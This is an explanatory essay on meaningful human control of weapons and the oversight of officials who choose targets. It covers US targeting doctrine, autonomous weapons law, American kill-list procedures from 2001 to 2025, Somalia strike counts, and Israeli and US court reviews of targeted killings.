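# Meaningful human control of lethal weapons, and who checks senior officials who choose targets

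## What it means to choose a target and to control a weapon

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time, authority and ability to intervene for a use of force to be truly their decision. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about exactly what it involves, mostly in debates about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Rules on such weapons usually require a human to control each use of lethal force, but they seldom address the separate questions of which human that should be and who may check that person.

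An official can have full control of a weapon and still choose targets for the wrong reasons. In an imagined case, a defence minister approves every drone strike in person. The minister reads each file, watches the live video, takes as long as the decision needs and can call off the missile until the last seconds. No machine picks any of the targets. This is about as much human control as anyone could want, on almost any definition. But the minister chooses the names for private reasons. One man is a witness in a corruption case, and another is owed money. Tighter control over the weapon would not protect either man. Somebody else might save them if that person could see the file, notice that the man in it is not a fighter, and stop the strike without the minister's permission.

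The opposite failure is also possible. A country could have honest officials, and independent judges could examine every category of target, but if it then releases a weapon whose operators cannot tell what it will hit, nobody controls that weapon.

### The steps of a targeting decision

The minister's habit of picking names alone departs from how armed forces are supposed to work. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the United States military, divides targeting into six phases and assigns people to each.

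Targeting starts with objectives. The president and the defense secretary give strategic guidance, and the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, turns it into targeting guidance. The targeting guidance covers which kinds of target have priority, what forces may do to them, and who besides the commander may validate targets or approve the final list.

Analysts then open a file on each proposed target, which may be a building, a piece of equipment, an organisation or an individual, and record what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. A commander who sees a high risk that the analysts have misread the target can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, but the agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target". A validation board or similar body then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the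 rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how forces may fight). Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. Subordinate commanders, national agencies and the commander's own staff then nominate the validated targets they want attacked in the coming period.

Specialists next match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Trained and certified staff produce the estimate, but the Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to rest on a number alone. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for the region, the defense secretary or the president decides. A military legal adviser (in the United States, a judge advocate) must be immediately available. Commanders at every level should consult one for advice, but they make the decision themselves.

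The commander approves, rejects or changes the list, and orders go out to the units. Before firing, the unit must confirm that it is aiming at the right person or object, a step called positive identification. It must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

Targets that appear at short notice go through a compressed version of the targeting process: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The legal requirements are the same, but the target file may contain less information. One aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can sometimes perform nearly the whole sequence.

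NATO uses a similar cycle. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concludes from it that selecting a target is a series of filters rather than a single choice. The outermost filter is political. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, decides which sets of targets may enter the process. If that is right, the pilot who releases the bomb may have chosen very little compared with the person who wrote the guidance. A head of government, minister or top commander can therefore choose who dies by approving a name or by setting the rules under which others approve names.

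The process contains real checks, but most of them are suited to catching mistakes made by subordinates. The analysts, the validation board and the lawyer all work under the commander or under the same president, and sensitive targets go up the chain of command until they reach the president. When the board's superiors name a target, the board checks their choice against their own guidance. The Joint Chiefs also allow a commander to depart from the manual in exceptional circumstances, and the commander judges whether the circumstances are exceptional.

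### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits what anyone in this chain may approve. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate to promote that law, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains the three rules that matter most here.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object such as a bridge or truck is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage. The United States interprets this definition broadly to include objects that sustain a war effort as well as those used to fight.

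A person can be a lawful target because of membership or because of conduct. A soldier is a lawful target as a member of the enemy's forces, whatever the soldier is doing, unless the soldier has surrendered or is too wounded or sick to fight. A civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief means to sell them, the theft is a crime but not participation in the war, so nobody may attack the thief for it. If the thief means to help the enemy, the theft counts as direct participation for as long as it lasts. The two thefts may look identical on a drone's video. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Membership is also hard to establish when the enemy is an armed group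 without uniforms, because officials have to infer it from intelligence.

Proportionality requires a commander to compare the civilian death, injury and damage that an attack may be expected to cause with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from it, and not to attack if the harm would be excessive. Whether the attack matches the enemy's violence is irrelevant. Indirect harm counts if the commander could reasonably foresee it. The commander makes the comparison before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. As Sari points out, the comparison applies only if the target is lawful, so a missile strike that kills only the minister's witness is unlawful even though it causes no incidental harm.

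The duty to take precautions in an attack requires people to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it, and call off an attack that proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. Some of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to cover both a minister who picks the target and the officer who launches the weapon.

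The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions concern the target and the harm, not the motive. Suppose the minister stops naming witnesses and instead takes a list of genuine enemy commanders and moves one to the top because of an old grudge. A strike on that commander may well satisfy all three rules. A lawyer checking its legality could approve it in good faith, and only someone with the authority to ask why this man came first would find anything wrong.

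Outside armed conflict the rules are much stricter. In a working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) restated that human rights law allows force in law enforcement only when it is absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Belonging to a hostile group is not enough to justify it. An official who wants to kill a suspect therefore gains a lot by classifying the situation as an armed conflict, and the government that wants the strike is normally the first to classify it.

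### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the loop

Machines now do part of this work, and the law treats them differently depending on what they do. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The United States, the ICRC and the text that the chair of the Geneva talks circulated in June 2026 all use similar definitions. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and observe that it does not require artificial intelligence and that it includes decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines.

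The usual example of an autonomous weapon is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected United States Navy ships since 1980. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, tracks them and fires without input from an operator during the engagement. Like other autonomous weapons, it uses a target profile, a general description that its sensors can match, such as a shape, a speed or a heat signature. Someone chose that profile, and therefore the full range of objects that might fit it, but the user does not choose the particular object that the weapon will strike.

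This causes little trouble at sea, where only missiles are likely to fit the profile. It causes more when the targets are people. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier raising one to shoot may look much the same to a sensor. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and confines the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

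The ICRC and Sari disagree about when anyone can verify such a target. The ICRC holds that users must assess, before activation, the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use. That is possible only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual person or object, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found one. On this reading, some of the checking must happen after activation, either by a person who looks again or by the machine, and the ICRC does not accept that machines may make legal judgements. The two readings have nearly the same effect for Phalanx on the open sea, but not in a city.

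A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. Project Maven, a United States Department of Defense programme, applies image recognition to video, satellite pictures and other intelligence, and marks objects for analysts to examine. The ICRC does not count such a system as an autonomous weapon, even if its output feeds one, as long as a human makes the decision. How much the human decides can still vary. Sari notes that automated tools may reduce an operator's role to confirming what the software has proposed.

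People often describe these arrangements by the human's place in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing:

- In the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. An officer who must approve each target that Maven has flagged is in the loop.
- On the loop, the machine can proceed by itself while a person watches and can stop it, like a sailor supervising Phalanx.
- Out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. A buried landmine is the plainest case.

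Sources apply these labels differently to the same kind of weapon. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), puts Phalanx out of the loop because a human monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. The ICRC describes close-in defensive guns of this type as human-supervised because the user can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on whether being able to stop an attack counts as supervision when there may be no time to do it. The American definition of an autonomous weapon avoids this question by including weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon can be autonomous with a human on the loop.

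That is one reason states have looked for better standards than having a human in the loop. These include the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that United States policy has required since 2012 and the competing accounts of meaningful human control. Having a human in the loop also doesn't specify who that human is, so the minister in the imagined case meets the standard every time.

### Legal review of new weapons

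One legal check takes place before anyone chooses a target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (This provision is distinct from the campaign group called Article 36.) The United States has not joined the protocol, but the US Army has its own regulation on the legal review of weapons.

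Autonomous weapons make the review harder. To clear one, the reviewer must be able to anticipate what it will do in normal or expected use. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's behaviour, using it amounts to "blind firing", which the law already forbids. The state must review the weapon again if later changes, including those from machine learning, alter how it selects or engages targets.

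This kind of review can stop a weapon that nobody can aim lawfully. It does not check the names on a strike list, so an ordinary guided missile would pass whatever the minister meant to do with it. It is less clear how far the duty to review weapons extends to software such as Maven. Sari treats autonomous weapons as weapons in the legal sense because they apply force themselves, whereas decision-support systems do not. But Article 36 also covers a new "means or method of warfare", so a government could review targeting software under it.

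## From 2001: named people approved for killing by a few senior officials

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began to draw up lists of people to kill and to carry out strikes against them. A named-target strike, usually called a targeted killing, is a planned attack on an identified person. In the strikes described here, people wrote the files, chose the names and gave the orders, so autonomous weapons were not to blame when the wrong person died.

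### The first lists

Six days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a secret memorandum that let the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kill people on a "high-value target list" without asking him again. The list began with about two dozen terrorist leaders, according to Zenko's *Targeted Killings and America's 'Kill Lists'*.

Priest (2011), in *Inside the CIA's "Kill List"*, described how the CIA added a name to the list. Analysts condensed intercepted calls, informants' reports and surveillance video into a dossier of two to five pages. Every dossier ended with the same sentence, asserting that the man posed "a current and ongoing threat to the United States". A couple of times a month, a secretary brought one to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, who read it alone in his office. Rizzo, the lawyers in the agency's Counterterrorism Center and the head of its clandestine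 service then accepted or rejected the name.

The Justice Department had given the lawyers no written criteria, and nobody had told them what "current" meant, so Rizzo decided for himself that information more than six months old was too old. He rejected some nominations for that reason, and every six months the lawyers reviewed the whole list and removed some people. The list never held more than two or three dozen names. The process seems to have been careful, but a single lawyer at the agency that wanted to carry out the killings set the main test for who could be killed.

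The CIA's list was one of several. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum of senior security officials, reviewed its own list at weekly meetings with the president and vice president, and the military kept others. Priest's sources told her that nobody coordinated the lists. Depending on the agency and the country, a strike needed approval from a tactical commander, a cabinet member or the president.

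### The Afghan list and the Disposition Matrix

The Joint Prioritized Effects List named people in the Afghan war whom NATO and American forces meant to kill, capture or watch. Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2015), which drew on secret NATO and intelligence documents, reported that the list had 669 people on it in the summer of 2010 and as many as 750 at times. The serial numbers were much higher, presumably because names were added and removed. They had reached 2,058 by October 2009, and a man hunted by a British helicopter crew in February 2011 was number 3,673.

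The regional military commander decided whether to add a name after a long period of gathering evidence from tapped phones, informants and photographs. Headquarters in Kabul became involved when a strike might kill civilians. As a rule of thumb, the top commander there could approve a strike expected to kill up to ten civilians, and a higher NATO headquarters decided if the estimate was larger.

The list was so long that it reached far below the Taliban's leaders. Number 3,673 was a mid-level commander with a priority of three on a scale of one to four. The aircrew attacking him lost sight of him while circling, and their missile killed a boy and badly wounded the boy's father. Another entry was an Afghan corporal suspected of joining an attack on coalition troops. The officers considering whether to kill him noted that his death would "send a clear message" to other potential infiltrators,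 a reason that had little to do with the threat he himself posed.

Drug traffickers were added to the list after NATO defence ministers declared drug networks legitimate targets in October 2008. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, Bantz John Craddock, thought it unnecessary to prove that a dealer's money reached the Taliban. A German NATO general, Egon Ramms, called Craddock's order illegal, and after a dispute within the alliance NATO required an individual investigation of each such target. According to Zenko, two American generals told Senate staff that adding someone to a similar target list, with 367 names, required two verifiable human sources and substantial further evidence. The standard for later identifying a listed person could be much looser. According to Der Spiegel, if a suspect gave his name once on a monitored call, forces could treat a match to his voice as positive identification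 for the next 24 hours.

From 2010 the Obama administration built a database to combine the separate CIA and special forces lists. It became known as the Disposition Matrix after *The Washington Post* revealed it in October 2012. An entry gave a suspect's biography, associates and known locations, and plans for finding, capturing or killing that person. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools the analysis of the intelligence agencies, proposed names at the White House's request. Agencies reviewed the names every three months, and the results went to John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser. The president had to approve killings outside Pakistan.

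The lawyer Robert Chesney defended the database as a way to show officials all their options at once, including capture, and denied that it changed policy. He may be right, but the new arrangement also ended the Pentagon's and the NSC's separate reviews of names. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still had to make sure the military carried out the killings, but no longer had a say in whether they should happen.

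### The white paper and the "informed, high-level official"

Anwar al-Aulaqi, a cleric born in New Mexico, was an American citizen, so the government's lawyers had to explain why the Constitution allowed it to kill him without a trial. They first did so in a secret memo, the Justice Department's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010). A CIA drone killed him in Yemen on 30 September 2011. That November the department drafted a shorter white paper, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011). A leak made it public in February 2013, and the department released an official copy within days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoJ White Paper Released as a Matter of "Discretion"*.

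The white paper covers a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied force who is abroad, away from active battlefields. Killing such a person is lawful, the department concluded, if three conditions hold:

- An "informed, high-level official" has determined that the person poses an imminent threat of violent attack against the United States.
- Capture is infeasible, and the government keeps checking whether it becomes feasible.
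- The operation follows the law of war.

The argument depends on the meaning of "imminent". The department reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders plot continually, that the government cannot know of every plot, and that a chance to strike may not come again. If officials had to wait until preparations were complete, they might be too late. The official can therefore approve killing an operational leader who is continually involved in planning attacks, without "clear evidence that a specific attack" will happen soon. A person who has recently taken part in threatening activities also qualifies if there is "no evidence suggesting that he has renounced or abandoned" them. Under that rule a lack of information counts against the target, because a person who has given up the fight still qualifies if American intelligence has no evidence of it.

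The capture condition is flexible too. Capture counts as infeasible if the host country refuses consent or if nobody could carry it out within the window of opportunity. Undue risk to American personnel may also count.

The lawyers assessed the right to due process with a balancing test from a Supreme Court case about a citizen held as an enemy fighter. The test weighs the individual's interest against the government's, including the burden of giving the person more process. They accepted that no private interest outweighs a person's life, but still concluded that the Constitution required no further process before a strike. The court had let soldiers capture a fighter first and provide a hearing later if they meant to keep holding him, but a person killed in a strike cannot have a hearing afterward.

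The lawyers did not say which offices count as "high-level", define "informed", or give a standard of proof in the constitutional analysis. Nor did they require a second person to look at the evidence. They found "no appropriate judicial forum" for the constitutional questions because, they reasoned, a judge would have to second-guess predictions about when to use force. Their reasoning also assumes that the target really is a senior al-Qaeda leader, which is the fact that a mistaken or dishonest official would get wrong.

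The department said it was not setting minimum requirements, and al-Aulaqi's case did receive more review. The 2010 memo relied on a review of the facts by the highest intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams' *US Forced to Release Memo on Extrajudicial Drone Killing of US Citizen* (2014). Several people had therefore seen the evidence, but all of them were inside the executive branch. The public saw none of it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Memo gives U.S. broad powers to kill Al Qaeda targets* (2013) described the response to the white paper in Congress as "muted".

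### From nomination to the president under the 2013 rules

Three months after the leak, President Obama approved written rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, so the rules did not cover the war in Afghanistan. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance, set out how officials should nominate, review and approve a named person as a target.

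Only an agency that carries out strikes could formally nominate someone, and its general counsel first had to confirm that the person was a lawful target. The agency then wrote a profile, which had to point out gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. National Security Council lawyers consulted the Justice Department about every nomination.

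The package went next to the deputies, the second-ranking officials of the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the CIA and other security bodies. They had to ask whether they could "conclude with confidence" that the person met the standard, taking into account credible information that cast doubt on it. Their chiefs, called principals, then gave final positions. If the principals agreed unanimously, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after making sure the president knew of it, but could not delegate that decision. The president decided only if the principals disagreed and the agency still wanted to go ahead, or if the target was an American.

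The standards were stricter than the law of war. The person had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. A strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt, whereas the law of war accepts civilian deaths that are not excessive. The agency also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed. Officials reviewed every approved name once a year, and any deputy could propose removing one at any time.

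### The changes of 2017, 2022 and 2025

President Trump replaced this system in his first year. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), agencies proposed standing "operating principles", which could cover a persistent campaign as well as a single operation. Each proposal stated how far down the chain of command the power to approve strikes would go, so senior officials could approve a campaign against a group and leave the choice of individual targets to others. The president had to approve if the group was not already cleared for attack, and in some other circumstances that are partly redacted. Agencies no longer had to separate named leaders from other targets. The threat test now applied to the group rather than the individual, and required that the group be fighting the United States or pose a continuing, imminent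 threat to it. The text kept the standard of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed.

President Biden largely reversed this in October 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required the president to personally approve each named target, who again had to pose a continuing, imminent threat as an individual. Strikes on anyone else, or strikes that departed from the standards, needed an exception called a variance. Agencies could still defend partner forces under attack without going through this process.

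Trump rescinded the 2022 rules on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 text, which has been in force since, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive for Africa Command, the American military headquarters for most of the continent, that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth shared the story with the comment "Correct". A defence official told Ceder (2025), in *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, that high-ranking officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Drug cartels were already receiving that designation, months before the first strikes on alleged smuggling boats.

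### The case for deciding at the top

Officials adopted senior approval, at least in its stricter forms, as a safeguard, though critics of the kill lists often treat it as the scandal. In August 2010, after drone strikes in Pakistan had killed civilians and public anger there had grown, CIA director Leon Panetta announced that he would personally approve every strike in the country. The Biden White House told Congress in its *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) that the administration's review process was meant to keep operations lawful and consistent with American values and interests.

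It is sensible to have senior officials in the capital approve strikes, because they see more of the consequences than a field commander does. The commander wants the enemy in front of the troops weakened now and doesn't have to deal with the ally whose citizens die. The officials also come from departments with different interests, and each can object. According to CBS News's description of a leaked 2013 study, strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed the agreement of all seven decision-makers, including the president.

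Afghanistan allows a rough comparison within one war. Most regional commands could add names themselves. The German-run northern command had to send a detailed file to a headquarters near Berlin and then to the defence ministry, which accepted only people who had ordered, prepared or taken part in attacks. In September 2010 only 11 of the 744 people on the list were associated with the north. Germany also saw its mission as stabilisation rather than war, so the extra review can't take all the credit, but it probably kept some names off. (German forces did supply information for the list, as Conrad (2014), in *Germany and the death lists*, reported.)

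Senior approval also makes it clearer who is responsible. Voters can remove a president but not a colonel, and a president who has signed the order cannot easily blame a subordinate. In practice, some procedures have weakened this accountability. A panel of officials began nominating Americans for killing partly to "protect" the president, according to a former official in a Reuters report that Zenko cites. The 2013 rules also partly separated the president from the decision, since he might only be told of it. Biden's memorandum came closest to making the president directly responsible.

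But approval by senior officials takes time. Ceder reported that military leaders complained White House involvement had made them too slow to hit targets that might soon move. An NSC spokesman, Brian Hughes, blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). Yet a senior Defense Department official who described the new policy to CBS News conceded that faster approval by more people raises the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

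### Strike numbers in Somalia

If senior approval restrains commanders, strikes should rise when presidents delegate it. Somalia is the best place to test this, because the rules changed several times while the main enemies, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State, stayed the same. New America's *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like* counts 48 strikes there in Obama's two terms, 219 in Trump's first and 51 under Biden. Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026) reports that Africa Command counted 10 strikes in 2024 and 124 in 2025. The count for 2026 had reached 68 by late June, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

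The jump in 2025 is far too big to be a counting error, but other things changed besides delegation. FDD's Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 132 strikes in 2025, slightly more than Africa Command does. At least 77 hit Islamic State while troops from Puntland, in the north-east, fought to drive it out of the mountains. Without those strikes, 55 remain, still over five times the total for 2024. The Puntland offensive had largely quietened by 2026, but the United States still carried out at least 74 strikes that year by mid-July. Al-Shabaab's recovery may partly explain this, since the group has retaken much of the territory it lost in 2022 and 2023.

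Many strikes did not need White House approval. New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* (2024) sorted that year's 19 declared operations by purpose. Three targeted leaders. The other 16 were classed as defending partner forces, though some looked more like support for a Somali offensive. The yearly total therefore depends heavily on how much Somali troops are fighting.

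The harder problem is that the president who delegated approval also wanted more strikes. Trump said that he had personally ordered the attack of 1 February 2025, before Hegseth signed the directive. A president who wants more strikes can approve them himself or let others approve them, and the totals will be much the same. In Pakistan, CIA strikes rose from 35 in 2008 to 53 in 2009 and 117 in 2010, and Panetta took over approval of each strike during the busiest of those years. Requiring senior approval can restrain commanders when senior officials want to restrain them, but there is no sign that it limits the senior officials themselves.

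### Secrecy, imminence and self-judgement

Outsiders could seldom read the rules, let alone the files. The administration published a summary of the 2013 guidance immediately but did not release the text until 2016. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) objected that even the text did not reveal what kind of intelligence justified killing someone. Trump's first administration would not admit that the 2017 rules existed, as the Japanese legal scholar 三宅 (Miyake) noted, and newspapers and campaigners had to sue for them. The CIA cannot acknowledge its targeting procedures at all, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *JP 3-60 Joint Targeting and U.S. Targeted Killings*.

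Congress knew more than the public did but had little control over who was targeted. Priest reported that eight senior members affirmed the CIA's approval process without much discussion, and that the agency did not ask them to approve individual names. The 2013 and 2022 rules did not give members a vote on names either, though both required notices to selected members after strikes. Those members were also to receive regular updates on the approved names under the 2013 rules, and the results of the annual review under the 2022 rules.

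The broad definition of imminence worries critics because it removes the one condition that an outsider might have tested. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objected that the white paper's authority extends to threats that are not imminent in any ordinary sense. The Justice Department had a reasonable argument for acting early, since a government that waits for the last stage of a plot may well be too late, but that is not a reason to let officials act without anyone else checking that the target is plotting.

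The same officials also largely judged the results. Under the 2013 guidance, the agency that had carried out a strike reported within 48 hours on whether it had met the criteria and how many combatants had died. The 2017 rules called for "independent" analysis after each operation, to be done by the departments themselves. Der Spiegel found that forces in Afghanistan treated a target's bodyguards, drivers and male attendants as enemy combatants regardless of their actual status, so their classification was decided before any strike. Inside and outside counts could differ enormously. The CIA put the toll of 220 strikes in Pakistan between July 2008 and June 2011 at some 1,400 militants and about thirty civilians. A monitoring centre in Islamabad, which worked from news reports and covered a longer period, counted 2,052 dead, "mostly civilians". Nobody without access to the files could say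 which count was more accurate. Since 2025, Africa Command has often left casualty estimates out of its announcements.

No version of the rules bound the president, either. The 2013 text let the president approve a lawful strike outside its terms, and the 2017 text kept the president's "prerogative to authorize action inconsistent with this guidance". Presidents replaced the rules in 2017, 2022 and 2025 without a vote in Congress. If the minister who wanted a corruption witness dead had run an American agency in 2013, they would have had to convince the other departments, or else the president, that the witness was a terrorist. A president with the same motive could have used the exception for fleeting opportunities. That exception required a proposal from one agency head and a separate legal review, but the president could dismiss the people responsible for both.

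## From 2006: what courts and parliamentary inquiries did about those decisions

A president can dismiss an agency head or a government lawyer, but not a judge. Relatives of the dead, campaigners and members of parliament have therefore tried to bring named-target strikes before outside reviewers, who can examine a targeting decision and do not answer to the officials who made it.

### Israel: conditions for a strike and an investigation afterwards

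In January 2002 two human rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to end the government's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The government replied that judges should not review combat decisions. The court disagreed in its judgment of 14 December 2006 (HCJ 769/02). Aharon Barak, who had just retired as the court's president, wrote that the case concerned the right to life and mostly raised questions of law, which are for judges to answer.

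The government wanted the court to recognise a class of "unlawful combatants" whom soldiers could attack at any time. Barak declined and applied the ordinary test for civilians, direct participation in hostilities, to members of armed groups. But he read the test broadly. It covers people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out, and a member can still be targeted during a brief rest between attacks. Someone who only sells the group food or medicine remains protected.

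Barak then set four conditions. The army needs well-founded information about who the person is and what they have done. It may not kill someone it could stop by less harmful means, such as an arrest that doesn't put soldiers or bystanders at too much risk. The strike must be proportionate. Finally, as The Jerusalem Post's *High Court allows conditional targeted killings* reported, an independent and thorough investigation must follow immediately to determine whether the strike was justified, and the state should compensate innocent civilians in appropriate cases.

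The judges ruled on a policy without deciding whether any particular strike was lawful. They neither banned targeted killing nor approved it in general. One of the petitioners, the Public Committee against Torture in Israel, warned that the ruling could encourage more of it. But the government had to meet the conditions, the last of which required someone outside the operation to look at the evidence.

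One inquiry examined the death of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch. On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza City where he was staying. It killed him, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter and others. *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, the Israeli government's official summary of the inquiry, gives the number of uninvolved civilians killed as 13. Al Mezan, a Palestinian human rights group, counted eight children among the dead, 150 people injured and 69 houses damaged.

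Members of the Israeli protest group Yesh Gvul petitioned the Supreme Court for a criminal investigation. According to JMCC, a Palestinian media centre, they wanted it to cover the air force chief, the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister, Ariel Sharon. After the judges intervened, the state offered a committee of inquiry instead, and the petitioners accepted. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appointed its three members in January 2008. The chairman, Tzvi Inbar, had been the army's top lawyer. The others were Yitzhak Eitan, a reserve major general, and Yitzhak Dar. Friedman's *Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel* identifies Dar as a former agent of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. When Inbar died in 2009, Benjamin Netanyahu replaced him with Tova Strasberg-Cohen, a retired Supreme Court justice.

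One member of the commission had served in the Shin Bet, which had classified Shehadeh as a target, so he was reviewing his former agency's work. But the commission had access to a great deal of information, including testimony from senior political and security officials. Its full report was classified, and the public received a shorter version. Representatives of the victims refused to appear before the commission.

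The commission reported in February 2011 that Shehadeh was a lawful target and that the harm to civilians was, in hindsight, disproportionate. The planners had twice called off the strike because his daughter was in the house. They knew much less about the garage and huts next door, where most of the civilians died. The Shin Bet had studied Shehadeh for a long time but had only a few days to find out who lived around him. Most of the senior officials involved told the commission they would not have gone ahead if they had foreseen the result.

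Nobody was punished. The commission found no criminal or disciplinary offence and blamed an intelligence failure. It recommended no personal measures, partly because years had passed and the decision-makers had left the security forces, so the slowness of the review counted in their favour. In the Israeli government's summary, those decision-makers are the heads of the Shin Bet and the army, and ministers appear mainly as people who needed better information from them. Yesh Gvul called the report a whitewash.

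Some of the commission's recommendations would make a later review easier. It said officials should transcribe every discussion that leads to a decision on a targeted killing, keep the transcript until any external committee has finished, and tell ministers about serious disagreements. Before the Shehadeh strike, the deputy heads of both the Shin Bet and the army had voiced objections or doubts. The commission praised them for speaking up and for accepting their superiors' decision.

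### The two suits over Anwar al-Aulaqi

American courts had a chance to act before a strike. In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi, a former Yemeni minister, sued President Obama, the defense secretary and the CIA director after newspapers reported that his son Anwar was on military and CIA kill lists. He asked the court to forbid them to kill his son unless Anwar posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that nothing short of lethal force could stop, and to make the government disclose its targeting criteria. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), that December.

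The father lacked standing, meaning he was not the right person to bring the claim. A parent has no constitutional right to the company of an adult child, so the rights at stake were Anwar's. His father could assert them as a "next friend" only by showing that Anwar could not come to court himself and that the suit served Anwar's wishes. Bates found that he had shown neither. Anwar could walk peacefully into the American embassy, where the government said it would not use force against him, or contact a lawyer over the internet. He had been giving interviews and publishing articles while in hiding, without saying in any of them that he wanted to sue. In one article he wrote that Muslims need not accept the rulings of courts that contradict the law of Allah.

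Bates also held that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that judges have no workable standard for answering. He would have had to decide how close Anwar was to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, whether that branch was part of the existing armed conflict, how imminent the threat was, and whether other means could deal with it. A higher court had recently refused to judge President Clinton's missile strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant, and Bates thought the same reasoning covered a strike on a person. He called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling" and admitted that no court seemed ever to have used the political question doctrine to dismiss a citizen's claim that American action abroad had violated his personal rights.

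As a fallback, the government claimed the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. A judge may have to dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence. The government supported its claim with long classified declarations from the defense secretary and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA. Bates read them but did not need to rule on the privilege because the case had already failed.

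Judge Bates denied that his ruling gave the president "unreviewable authority" to kill any American he labelled an enemy. Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) replied that it did, for everyone except al-Aulaqi, as long as the president kept the target's name secret. A reader objected that Bates had discussed surrender only in relation to standing, and the opinion supports that objection. But the point about secrecy still holds, because people who don't know they are listed have no reason to surrender or sue.

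Nasser al-Aulaqi did not appeal. The strike that killed his son Anwar in September 2011 also killed Samir Khan, another American in the same vehicle. Two weeks later, a strike aimed at someone else killed Anwar's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, who was born in Denver. The families sued four senior officials personally for damages, and the case went to a different judge, Rosemary Collyer.

In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to treat the case as a political question. She wrote that war powers do not give the government "carte blanche" to take a citizen's life without due process or any judicial review. The claims for Khan and Abdulrahman failed because nobody had targeted them, and the Constitution does not provide a remedy for negligence. She found it plausible that officials had denied Anwar due process.

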